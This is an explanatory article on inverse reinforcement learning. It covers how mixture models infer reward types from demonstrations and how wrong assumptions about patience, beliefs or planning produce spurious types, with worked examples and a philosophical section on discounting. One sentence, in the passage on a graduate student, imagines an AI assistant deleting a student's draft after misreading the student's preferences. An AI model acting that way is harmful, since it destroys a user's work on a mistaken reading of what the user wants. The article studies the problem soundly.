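# Spurious reward clusters caused by wrong assumptions about discounting and planning

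## How reward types are inferred from a mixed pool of demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a demonstrator (a person, animal or program) values from a record of its behaviour. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each pair of state and action, to measure how much the demonstrator values it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications ranging from copying an expert pilot's helicopter manoeuvres to predicting taxi routes. Many records pool the behaviour of many demonstrators without noting what each one wanted. The analyst must then also sort the demonstrators into reward types, which are groups whose members share one inferred reward function.

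Sorting demonstrators into reward types depends on a decision model, an assumed rule that turns values into choices. Most such models assume that everyone has the same patience, full foresight and correct beliefs about the world, but people differ in all three. Two demonstrators with identical values can therefore behave differently, and if the model allows only rewards to vary between people, it may assign them to separate types. A type that exists only for this reason is a spurious reward type.

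### From values to choices

A taxi driver choosing between two trips has to consider both the pay and the destination, since a well-paid trip may end where the next passenger is hard to find. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) uses this example to introduce the Markov decision process, the standard model of such choices. It consists of a set of states (where the taxi is), a set of actions (which trip to take), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as the same reward now, so at γ = 0.95 a reward fourteen steps ahead counts about half as much.

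The value of an action combines its immediate reward with whatever it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the continuation value, meaning the value the demonstrator expects from s′ onward.

A flawless planner would take the action with the highest Q every time. Real behaviour is messier, and flawless behaviour would tell an observer little anyway: as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it "explains" any record at all. Much of the field works instead with a soft-optimal policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and this one makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the action value divided by a temperature λ:

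π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Cao and colleagues derive the formula from a planner that maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices (entropy measures how spread out they are). For such a planner V(s) equals λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ). Every action keeps some positive probability. As λ falls towards zero the planner nearly always takes the best action, and as λ rises the choices flatten towards an even split.

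Suppose a forager can eat a small fruit now, worth 4, or wait one step for a larger one, worth 5. Neither choice leads to any further reward. At γ = 0.95, the action value is 4.75 for waiting and 4 for eating now. The forager waits about 98% of the time with λ = 0.2 but about 68% of the time with λ = 1, even though the fruits are worth the same to it in both cases.

### Running the model backwards

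Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the choice frequencies and looks for the reward. Even with unlimited data the answer is not unique, but for a soft-optimal policy Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains. With n states and k actions the reward has n × k entries. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. They proved that, for known λ, γ and transitions, every reward function consistent with the policy has the form

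r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for some function v that the analyst may choose at will. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

Moving from one choice of v to another is potential shaping, which adds a reward for being in a state and subtracts the discounted value of that reward for entering it. Suppose we add 2 to the forager's reward in the state where the large fruit is ripe, and subtract 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 from the reward for waiting. Waiting now gives −1.9 immediately and 7 one step later, so its value is −1.9 + 0.95 × 7 = 4.75, the same as before. In general, shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, and that amount cancels in the ratio that defines the policy. This works only because the subtracted reward is discounted with the forager's own γ.

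Multiplying every reward and the temperature λ by the same positive constant also leaves the policy unchanged, because Q/λ does not change. A forager who values the fruits at 8 and 10 and has λ = 0.4 still waits 98% of the time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity from shaping remains in a close relative of this model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies the same exponential rule to the action values of a flawless planner. The results assume that the data came from the modelled process. Skalse and colleagues doubt that this holds for people, whose demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

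Both ambiguities matter for sorting demonstrators. Two reward functions can differ in every entry and still describe the same behaviour, so an analyst has to pick one representative of each equivalent family before comparing demonstrators. Zhu and colleagues do this by centring the rewards within each state and fixing their overall size. More commonly, analysts fix λ at one value for the whole pool. This settles the scale, but because of the scaling rule, it also makes someone with λ = 0.1 look exactly like someone with λ = 0.2 and rewards twice as large.

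### Letting the data choose the number of types

Fitting one reward function to a mixed pool gives an average that may not describe anyone in it. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) instead estimated a separate reward for each demonstration, linked to the others only through a common prior. Their model also let each demonstration have its own temperature, but it did not group the demonstrations. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did so the same year by alternating between assigning trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward, though the analyst had to choose the number of clusters in advance. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes how Yang and colleagues later applied this approach to students using tutoring software and reported subtypes of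 learner.

Choi and Kim's 2012 paper *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* removed the need to fix the number of reward functions in advance. It placed a Dirichlet process mixture over reward functions, a Bayesian clustering model that infers both the number of clusters and their contents.

The prior in a Dirichlet process mixture is usually described as a Chinese restaurant process (*A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, 2011), in which customers represent demonstrations and tables represent reward types. Customers enter one at a time. The n-th customer joins an occupied table with probability (people at that table)/(n − 1 + α) and takes a new table with probability α/(n − 1 + α), so a larger concentration parameter α makes new tables more likely. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*,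 derives the same probabilities by letting the number of components in an ordinary mixture go to infinity, and notes that any two customers share a table with probability 1/(1 + α). For 20 customers, the expected number of tables, which is the sum of the new-table probabilities, is about 3.6 at α = 1 and about 8.5 at α = 5. The prior can therefore favour many more types than the pool contains, in which case the data have to reduce that number.

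In the reward version each customer is a trajectory and each table is a reward function. The sampler takes one trajectory out of its cluster and reconsiders where it belongs, using these weights:

- existing cluster: (number of other trajectories in it) × (likelihood of the trajectory under that cluster's reward)
- new cluster: α × (likelihood of the trajectory under a fresh reward from the prior)

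Likelihood here means the probability that the decision model gives to the observed actions, multiplied over all steps. Because of this multiplication, likelihood affects the assignment far more than cluster size does. In an example with a 20-step trajectory and α = 5, cluster A has 12 other members and gives the observed actions a typical probability of 0.5 per step, cluster B has 7 and gives them 0.6, and a new reward gives them 0.4. The trajectory is assigned to cluster B with a probability of about 96%, because (0.6/0.5)^20 is about 38, while A's advantage in size is less than twofold. A modest but steady difference in fit therefore determines the assignment within a few dozen steps, whatever causes the difference.

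The exact rule for starting a new cluster averages the likelihood over every reward function the prior allows, which is rarely possible to compute. Neal warned that replacing this average with a few random draws can make new clusters much too rare, since most draws fit the trajectory badly. Choi and Kim avoid the average by alternating two steps. They first propose a cluster from the seating probabilities alone, draw a reward from the prior if the cluster is new, and accept the proposal with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old likelihood, capped at one. They then adjust each cluster's reward using the gradient of its posterior probability plus some noise. Over many repetitions, the resulting groupings approximate the posterior distribution over types.

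### How well the original method sorted demonstrators

Choi and Kim first tested their method on an 8 by 8 grid in which a simulated agent moves north, south, east or west and slips in a random direction one time in five. Each problem had three true reward functions defined over sixteen 2 by 2 blocks of cells, and each trajectory lasted 40 steps. Clustering helped little when there were few trajectories per agent. As the number grew, their method beat both fitting rewards separately and the algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which fixes the number of clusters in advance, even when that algorithm was limited to the correct number, three.

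The second test simulated three drivers on a three-lane road. One liked speed and the left lane, another liked speed and the right lane, and the third drove more slowly and liked hitting other cars. From three trajectories per driver, the method found 3.1 or 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior, and assigned the trajectories to them almost perfectly. Driving by the learned rewards lost about 0.35 in value on average by each driver's own standard, compared with 0.52 for separate fits and 4.53 for the older algorithm with a limit of three clusters. The older algorithm often got stuck in a poor solution.

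The third test is the most relevant to spurious types. Four players with different styles each contributed three runs of the video game *Mario Bros*, and the method returned five clusters. Choi and Kim count one mistake, a coin collector's run that joined the expert's cluster. But the method also split the runs of the player who liked killing enemies and avoided coins into two clusters. Both had the maximum reward for killing enemies, but the reward for coins was −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. The split may reflect a real change in how the player approached one run, or it may be noise. Either way, an analyst without the player labels would have reported an extra type of player.

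### A recent implementation

The method is still used mostly by specialists. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the amount of computation it needs, which makes continuous states and actions especially hard to handle. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented it with modern software and tested it on a 10 by 10 grid containing coloured objects, where sixteen yes-or-no features describe the objects nearest to each cell.

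Their first pool held 20 trajectories of 20 steps, half from a simulated expert that sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and half from one that did the opposite. After 500 sweeps through the data, the sampler found two clusters that matched the true grouping exactly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00 (a measure of agreement between groupings on which random assignment scores about 0). Separate runs of 300 sweeps were too short to recover this grouping. At every value of α tested, they produced three or four clusters instead of two, with an index between 0.46 and 0.67.

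The sampler inferred the rewards much less accurately than it grouped the demonstrations. After rescaling to unit length, the true weights were an average distance of 1.355 from the nearest recovered weights, close to the 1.414 between two unit vectors at right angles. This is hard to reconcile with Katupilla and Lakshminath's claim that the sampler recovered the relevant weights accurately. Part of the reason may be that the grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the expert that sought blue could only show that it avoided red. The sampler separated the two experts because they moved differently, which did not require inferring their rewards correctly.

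Agreement fell to 0.58 with a third expert that sought black objects, and it was 0.48 on another grid that contained all three colours. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the sampler found three clusters in all runs, but they also report that on the second grid it held three only briefly and kept merging the experts that sought blue and black. Changing α did not help. They blame the overlap in behaviour, which seems right because experts with different rewards had walked similar paths. The likelihood rule implies that the sampler can also make the reverse error and separate people who have the same reward but behave differently.

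Differences in patience or consistency could not have caused that error in these tests. Katupilla and Lakshminath gave every demonstrator a discount factor of 0.95 and a choice precision of 5 (λ = 0.2), so their simulated experts differed only in their reward weights. Choi and Kim also use one discount factor and one precision for the whole pool. Zhu and colleagues let temperature vary between groups but keep a single known discount factor γ. A real pool of demonstrators will include impatient and careless people, and a model with these settings can account for their behavior only through the reward.

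## What counts as a spurious reward type

Some intensive-care clinicians take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that the clinicians share one reward function. They attribute faster weaning to a smaller discount factor, because it favours immediate changes in the patient's condition.

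Suppose two clinicians both assign a value of 4 to weaning a patient today and a penalty of 5 to the expected harm two days later, since some patients then need the tube put back. Waiting counts as 0. The slower clinician has γ = 0.95 and values weaning today at 4 − 0.95² × 5 = −0.51, so usually waits. The faster one has γ = 0.8 and values it at 4 − 0.8² × 5 = 0.8, so usually weans. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.95 for both and keeps the benefit at 4 can reproduce the faster clinician's choices only by cutting the penalty from 5 to about 3.55. The analyst would then report two reward types, one with a 29% smaller penalty for failed weaning, although both clinicians assign it the same penalty.

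### The definition

There is no standard definition of a spurious type, but published results supply most of the parts. Two clusters are a spurious pair if:

- their inferred rewards still differ once the analyst has removed shaping and scale;
- one and the same reward function produced the choices in both clusters;
- the difference would vanish if the decision model gave each demonstrator the right patience, foresight, beliefs and randomness.

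Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that preserves the average reward. Comparing inferred rewards by their raw values would be misleading, because a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

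To measure the distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate therefore replace each with a fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping or redistribution, rescale the representatives to the same size, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it is at most 1. If the only choice in the record is whether to wean today or wait, the rewards inferred for the two clinicians are at distance 1, because they rank the two options in opposite orders. With costs of 5 and 50, the distance would be 0, because both rewards would favour waiting.

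Whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on the discount factor. The previous section reshaped a forager's reward by adding 2 for reaching the ripe fruit and subtracting 1.9 for waiting, which didn't change the forager's choices at γ = 0.95. A forager with γ = 0.8 is indifferent between eating and waiting under the original reward (0.8 × 5 = 4), but prefers eating under the reshaped one because waiting is then worth only −1.9 + 0.8 × 7 = 3.7. So the analyst should compare inferred rewards at the discount factor the method assumed. In the second condition, "the same reward function" has to mean the same values for the same outcomes, up to scale, because people with different discount factors have no common shaping to remove.

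The third condition excludes clusters caused by a badly run sampler, such as the extra ones in Katupilla and Lakshminath's shorter runs. A longer run removed those clusters; correcting the decision model would not have removed them, because the model was already right.

Differences in how consistently people act are a borderline case. Zhu and colleagues describe two shoppers who want to reach the same electronics store, one walking straight there and the other turning into side corridors on the way. Rescaling the reward makes up for a wrong temperature, so the two shoppers' clusters will match once an analyst removes differences in scale. If the method forces all rewards to one size before fitting, rescaling can't compensate, and the method may infer that the second shopper values different things.

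### Cases that look similar

A clinician with γ = 0.95 who really does put the cost at 3.55 would behave exactly like the impatient one in this example, but would belong to a genuine separate type. Whether a type is spurious depends on how its members' choices came about, and a good fit to those choices does not reveal that.

A different problem arises when two clusters have rewards that no behaviour could distinguish, because the analyst has then given one type two names. As Skalse and colleagues argue, whether this does harm depends on whether all the indistinguishable rewards give the same answer for the intended use. A spurious type is worse in one respect. The costs of 5 and 3.55 predict different behaviour under the assumed model, so more data will make the analyst more confident that the types are distinct.

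A single person can also belong to two real types. Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks, assuming that the reward stays fixed within a track. If a stork pursued different aims in different years, its tracks belonged in different clusters. Some apparent changes in reward come from how the analyst defines the state. For example, someone who likes coffee in the morning and wine in the evening has one reward function if the state includes the time of day, but seems to have two if it does not.

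### Whether impatience is a value

The definition puts patience outside the reward function. One could object that the faster clinician does differ from the slower one in values, because preferring sooner to later is itself a value. Standard economics treats the discount factor this way, as part of a person's preferences. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. What people value shows in the trade-offs they accept when they understand what they are choosing.
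2. Accepting less in order to have it sooner is a trade-off like any other, such as accepting a smaller flat on a quieter street.
3. No fact outside the person makes one rate of exchange between sooner and later correct.
4. Discounting at a constant rate does not lead people to abandon their own plans.

If all four hold, an observer has no more reason to correct someone's discount factor than their taste in food.

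*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) gives a precise basis for the last premise. Suppose people in 1928 discount the first fifty years ahead steeply and later years gently. They will compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the gentle rate. People alive in 2000 will compare the same enjoyments at the steep rate, and will overturn any plan based on the earlier comparison. Only a constant rate avoids this conflict. Ramsey added that he did not assume the rate was the same for all individuals.

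The best case for this view involves two savers. Each has £100 now, nothing next year and access to 5% interest, and each values a year's spending by its logarithm. The saver with γ = 0.95 spends about £51 now, and the one with γ = 0.7 spends about £59. If an analyst assumes 0.95 for both, the second saver appears to value next year's spending only 74% as much as this year's, even before discounting. Asking the savers about small sums of money would not expose the mistake because, as Ramsey points out, anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and £1.05 in a year, however steeply they discount enjoyment. The second saver need not have any false belief, and no one else is affected by their having less to spend next year, so it is hard to say what, if anything, has gone wrong.

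The classic argument that something has gone wrong comes from Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*:

1. A person's good on the whole is a quantity made up of the goods of the different moments of a life.
2. Some of these moments differ only in when they occur.
3. Being earlier or later is not in itself a reason to give a moment more weight.

Sidgwick held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", so someone who takes a smaller present good over a greater future one has misjudged their own good. He allowed for differences in certainty, and for the possibility that a week ten years from now may matter more than a week now because the person's means or capacity for happiness will have grown. John Rawls adopted the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), holding that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of one's life.

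Ramsey, who is often cited on the same side, was asking how much a nation should save when he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to weakness of imagination. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes a private talk from 1925 in which Ramsey discounted the distant future to almost nothing. Dasgupta is persuaded by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and his paper on saving a public one. If that is right, citing Ramsey does little to support the case against an individual saver's impatience.

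The two arguments conflict over whether position in time can be a reason. Sidgwick says it cannot, and he treats this as self-evident, like an axiom of arithmetic, so he has little to offer a reader who does not find it self-evident. The weakest part of the taste argument is the condition "when they understand what they are choosing". If Ramsey's diagnosis applies to individuals, the impatient saver does not fully grasp what next year will be like, and the choice reveals less about the saver's values than it seems to. That is a psychological claim, and it could be true of only some savers.

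Some discounting reflects risk rather than impatience. If a later reward has a 5% chance of disappearing at each step, a perfectly patient person will act as though γ = 0.95. Sidgwick would accept this discounting because he allowed for differences in certainty. A fitted discount factor can therefore combine real risk, beliefs about risk and pure preference for the present.

On either view, the inferred cost of 3.55 is false. The faster clinician minds failed weaning as much as the slower one does, and the second saver values next year's spending as much as the first once it arrives, so both clusters are spurious as *reward* types. The two views differ on what should replace them. If patience is a taste, there are two real groups with the same reward function and different discount factors, and merging them would erase a difference that deserves respect. If impatience is an error, there is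 one group, and some of its members choose badly by their own standard. The taste view seems weaker for the clinicians than for the savers, because a clinician's impatience affects someone else's recovery.

### The smoker who wants to quit

Present bias is harder to defend as a taste because it breaks the fourth premise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the standard example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some of them take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110.

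Suppose an evening cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 4 and later harm worth 5. She multiplies everything that is not immediate by β = 0.6 and does not otherwise discount. In the morning both effects are in the future, so the cigarette is worth 0.6 × (4 − 5) = −0.6 and she resolves not to smoke. In the evening it is worth 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 and she smokes. An analyst who leaves out this bias will explain her evening smoking by a harm of only 3. That does not fit her morning resolution, so the analyst may conclude that her values changed during the day.

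O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), judge such cases by a long-run criterion. They evaluate a course of action as the person would from a distance, with no immediate stake, which amounts to dropping β. The reason is that the smoker gives an evening's pleasure extra weight over its consequences only when that evening arrives. A weight that depends only on when she evaluates the choice does not seem to express a view about the cigarette. By this criterion, smoking is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and is a mistake. She has the same values as an unbiased person who abstains, so a separate type for her evenings is spurious.

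Bernheim and Rangel object in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) that this gives one of her viewpoints authority over the others without sufficient grounds. The evening choice is also hers, and her morning self may be misjudging by forgetting how strong the craving is. They propose to call one option better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available, and to disregard a choice only on independent evidence, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The smoker chooses abstinence in advance and the cigarette on the spot, so their criterion ranks neither above the other.

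This objection concerns what would be good for her and doesn't change the description of her behaviour. If the numbers above are correct, the analyst's harm of 3 is still an artefact of omitting β. But an analyst who accepts the objection cannot also say that her "real" values favour quitting, because that claim requires the long-run criterion or something like it.

Present bias and a real change of values also predict different choices. Suppose she must decide in the evening, while smoking, whether to buy a cigarette for the following evening. If she is present-biased, she will decline, because tomorrow's cigarette is again worth −0.6. If her values really change in the evenings, and she expects them to change again the next evening, she will buy it.

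### Why false beliefs and short planning are clearer

Suppose the expected harm of 5 from early weaning comes from a 20% chance of a setback with a harm of 25. A clinician with γ = 0.95 who believes the chance is 14% will act just like the impatient clinician with γ = 0.8, and the analyst will again infer a harm of about 3.55. This belief, though, can be checked against the unit's records of how often weaning fails, and a clinician who learned the true rate would presumably want to act on it. We don't need a theory of welfare to tell that a mistaken probability is not a value. If the records show that this clinician's patients do have a 14% risk, the false belief is the analyst's, and the type is just as spurious.

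Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as ignoring bias. An analyst who attributes this behavior to an excessive preference for short-term rewards might decide that the student enjoys writing all night, and an AI assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

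Planning only a short way ahead has much the same effect. A clinician who considers only the next day never weighs the setback, so the analyst's model will assign it a penalty of zero. This differs from extreme impatience, even if the recorded choices are identical, because reminding the short-sighted clinician of the setback would change the decision. Thinking ahead takes effort, so someone with thirty patients may be right to stop at one day. Even then, the clinician's reluctance to spend time planning belongs in the model of planning, because it does not make a failed weaning any less bad in the clinician's eyes.

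### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The definition depends on which reward function produced the choices. In a simulation the programmer knows this function, but for people the analyst has to infer it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer it. They call the rule that turns a reward function into choices a planner. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a planner p and a reward function R such that applying p to R gives the observed policy.

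Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that outputs the observed policy no matter what reward function it receives. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because they already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

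The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and they show that three absurd pairs are almost as simple as any can be:

- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does;
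- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of these planner-reward pairs. Conversely, a few lines turn any pair that fits the policy into a program for it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also leaves the complexity almost unchanged. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish the smoker who values her health from one who wants to be ill, dislikes cigarettes and reliably chooses what she wants least.

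Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it must contain a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This is the weakest step in their argument, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a reasonable account of it could be long and still be the shortest available. The result about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot determine which explanation to choose.

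Modest assumptions rule out much of this. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out reversed signs, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. If the analyst knows some of the rewards, they can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards in the others. In experiments with simulated agents, learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network used to represent planners was so inexact that it reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. Yao and colleagues instead assume that all the experts share a reward. In practice this often narrows down the discount factors, but it also rules out any real difference in the experts' values. Econometricians have found that choices often don't reveal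 the discount factor, even when the rest of the planner is fixed.

Evidence other than a person's choices can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win. If she wanted money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half, whereas if she wanted to flatter Bob, she would estimate it from his behaviour and call when it was below one half. She calls in both cases, so an observer could tell the motives apart only by inspecting her calculation, as one might inspect a program, and correctly understanding what each variable stands for.

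With people, the nearest substitute is usually to ask them. If both clinicians estimate how often early weaning fails, comparing their estimates with the unit's records will show whether either holds a false belief. If both are right, the one who weans sooner may still be either impatient or less troubled by failure, and we can't tell which from the estimates.

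## How a mixture model splits people who share the same values

Suppose each demonstrator stands at a fork. One path reaches a near goal worth 1 in one step, and the other reaches a far goal worth 2 in five steps. Nobody can turn back, so the fork is the only choice. Everyone values the two goals the same way and has λ = 0.2, but half have γ = 0.95 and half have γ = 0.7. The example and its calculations are illustrative, not published results.

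For a patient demonstrator, the near goal is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the far goal is worth 0.95⁵ × 2 = 1.55. Under the soft-optimal rule, the difference of 0.60 gives odds of e^(0.60/0.2), or about 20 to 1, so this demonstrator picks the far goal with probability 0.95. For an impatient demonstrator, the near goal is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 and the far goal is worth 0.7⁵ × 2 = 0.34, so the probability of picking the far goal is only 0.14.

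Suppose an analyst assumes γ = 0.95 for everyone, fixes the near goal's value at 1, and looks for the far-goal value R that explains the impatient choices. Solving 0.95⁵ × R − 0.95 = −0.36 gives R = 0.76. The analyst concludes that these people value the far goal less than the near one, when they actually value it twice as much.

Other biases have the same effect. Someone with γ = 0.95 who wrongly believes the far goal has only a 38% chance of still being there on arrival will also pick it 14% of the time and seem to value it at 0.76. Someone who looks only four steps ahead doesn't notice the far goal, picks it about 1% of the time, and seems to value it at zero.

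### Why a good fit gives no warning

One might expect a wrong discount factor to show up as a poor fit. If the reward function is unrestricted, it can't. The first section gave the formula for all the rewards consistent with a policy when the analyst knows the demonstrator's discount factor. But the theorem of Cao and colleagues holds for every discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1, whether or not the demonstrator has it. If γ′ is the analyst's assumed value, the reward

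r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ′ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

reproduces the policy π exactly, for any function V.

Adding the discounted continuation value γ′ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) to this reward gives the action value Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s). The choice rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/λ), which is π(a | s) times a factor that is the same for every action in that state. That factor cancels, leaving π. V is also the value function the model would compute from this reward. Cao and colleagues prove this by showing that the largest gap between the two is at most γ′ times itself, so it must be zero.

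The proof assumes only that the policy depends on the current state and gives every action a positive probability. It therefore applies even to a demonstrator who is impatient, poorly informed, or not pursuing any goal.

If V is the demonstrator's own value function, computed with the true γ, the formula simplifies to the true reward plus (γ − γ′) times the expected continuation value. For the impatient demonstrator, γ − γ′ is −0.25, so the inferred reward subtracts a quarter of the expected future value at every step. This affects the far goal most because reaching it takes five steps. Other choices of V distribute the reduction differently. One of them puts it all on the far goal, which gives the value of 0.76.

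Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = λ log π, a reward that reflects only how often the demonstrator takes each action. Cao and colleagues point out that the widely used family of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect treats V as constant, and so assumes that demonstrators are myopic.

At the original fork, the false explanation (R = 0.76, γ = 0.95) and the true one (R = 2, γ = 0.7) predict exactly the same choices, so testing on held-out data would not reveal the error. The error matters when the environment changes. If the far goal moves to two steps away, it is worth 0.7² × 2 = 0.98 to the impatient demonstrator, who now picks it 80% of the time, while the analyst's model predicts 21%. Cao and colleagues give prediction in a changed environment as a main reason for inferring rewards, since a record of past behaviour is enough to imitate it in the old environment.

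### When a second type pays for itself

A mixture model will not add a cluster for every small improvement in fit, because its prior favours fewer clusters. Whether it separates patient people from impatient ones depends on how the improvement in fit compares with the prior's penalty for a second cluster. Suppose there are ten people of each kind and the concentration parameter α is 1. The model can put all twenty in one cluster or split them by patience into two.

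Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, give the prior probability of any grouping. It is the product of α × (size − 1)! over all clusters, divided by a number that depends only on α and the size of the pool. With α = 1, a single cluster of 20 people contributes 19!, and two clusters of 10 contribute 9! × 9!. The single cluster is therefore 923,780 times more probable before any data arrive. This is a prior penalty of 13.7 nats for the second cluster, where 13.7 is the natural logarithm of the ratio and each nat is a factor of about 2.7.

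Most of that penalty comes from specifying which people belong to which cluster. There are 92,378 ways to divide twenty people into two groups of ten, and the prior gives each the same probability. Their combined probability is a tenth that of the single cluster. So the prior only mildly penalizes having two equal types, but it takes a lot of evidence to single out one particular division.

Two clusters give the observed choices a higher likelihood than one. The best single value for the far goal is about 1.28, which predicts that everyone picks it 55% of the time. With two clusters, the values are 2.00 and 0.76, which correctly predict how often each kind of person picks it. The table gives the average log probability per choice in each case.

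| Demonstrator | Probability of far goal | Log probability, shared cluster | Log probability, own cluster | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.61 | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| γ = 0.7 | 0.14 | −0.76 | −0.40 | 0.36 |

With ten people of each kind and one observed choice per person, the gain is 10 × (0.42 + 0.36) = 7.8 nats. With two choices per person, the gain is 15.6 nats, slightly more than the prior penalty.

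Bayesian inference also penalizes the split for its extra parameter, the second cluster's own value for the far goal, because it averages over all the values that parameter might have taken. A common approximation sets this penalty at half the logarithm of the number of observed choices, or 1.8 nats for forty choices. That leaves the two arrangements about even after two choices each. After three, the split is ahead by about 7.7 nats, or odds of roughly 2,000 to 1.

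These figures are averages, so a particular pool may need a little more or less data. Individual assignments are also still uncertain, because about one impatient person in twenty will pick the far goal at least twice in three tries, and the model will assign them to the patient type.

Adding more people hardly changes the threshold. In a large pool, dividing people into two equal clusters subtracts about 0.69 nats per person from the split's score, and each choice a person makes adds 0.39 nats, so the model still needs about two choices per person to favor the split. A longer record for each person makes the false type almost certain.

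Adjusting α does little to prevent this, because it enters the comparison only once, as −log α, however long the records are. Katupilla and Lakshminath first tested a pool much like this one, but with twenty steps per trajectory. If their two experts had differed only in patience, and each step had been as informative as this fork, the gain would have been 156 nats. Keeping everyone in one cluster would then have required an α below 10⁻⁶⁰, and they used 5. Most steps on a grid are less informative than this fork, but the margin is very large.

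The mixture model will also assign a patient person who really does value the far goal at 0.76 to the false type, along with the impatient people. A wrong decision model can therefore also group together people who don't share values.

### When the reward is too simple to absorb the difference

Most methods restrict the reward function, for example to one number per goal or one weight per feature. A single restricted reward may not reproduce impatient behavior in every situation, and then the mixture model can split the impatient group again.

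Suppose that ten impatient people face the original fork and ten others face a fork where the far goal is two steps away. If the analyst assumes γ = 0.95 and fits one number for the far goal to each group separately, the first ten seem to value it at 0.76 and the second ten at 1.36. The best single value for all twenty is about 1.12, which predicts that the two groups will pick the far goal 40% and 58% of the time, when the true rates are 14% and 80%. By the same calculation as before, splitting the twenty into two clusters is justified after about six choices each. If the patient people form another cluster at 2.00, the analyst has found three types among people who share one reward function.

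Choi and Kim's method clusters trajectories rather than people, so a single impatient person who started from different places could appear in two clusters. Giving each fork its own reward would restore a perfect fit and bring the impatient people back into one cluster, but it would also remove the only sign that anything was wrong.

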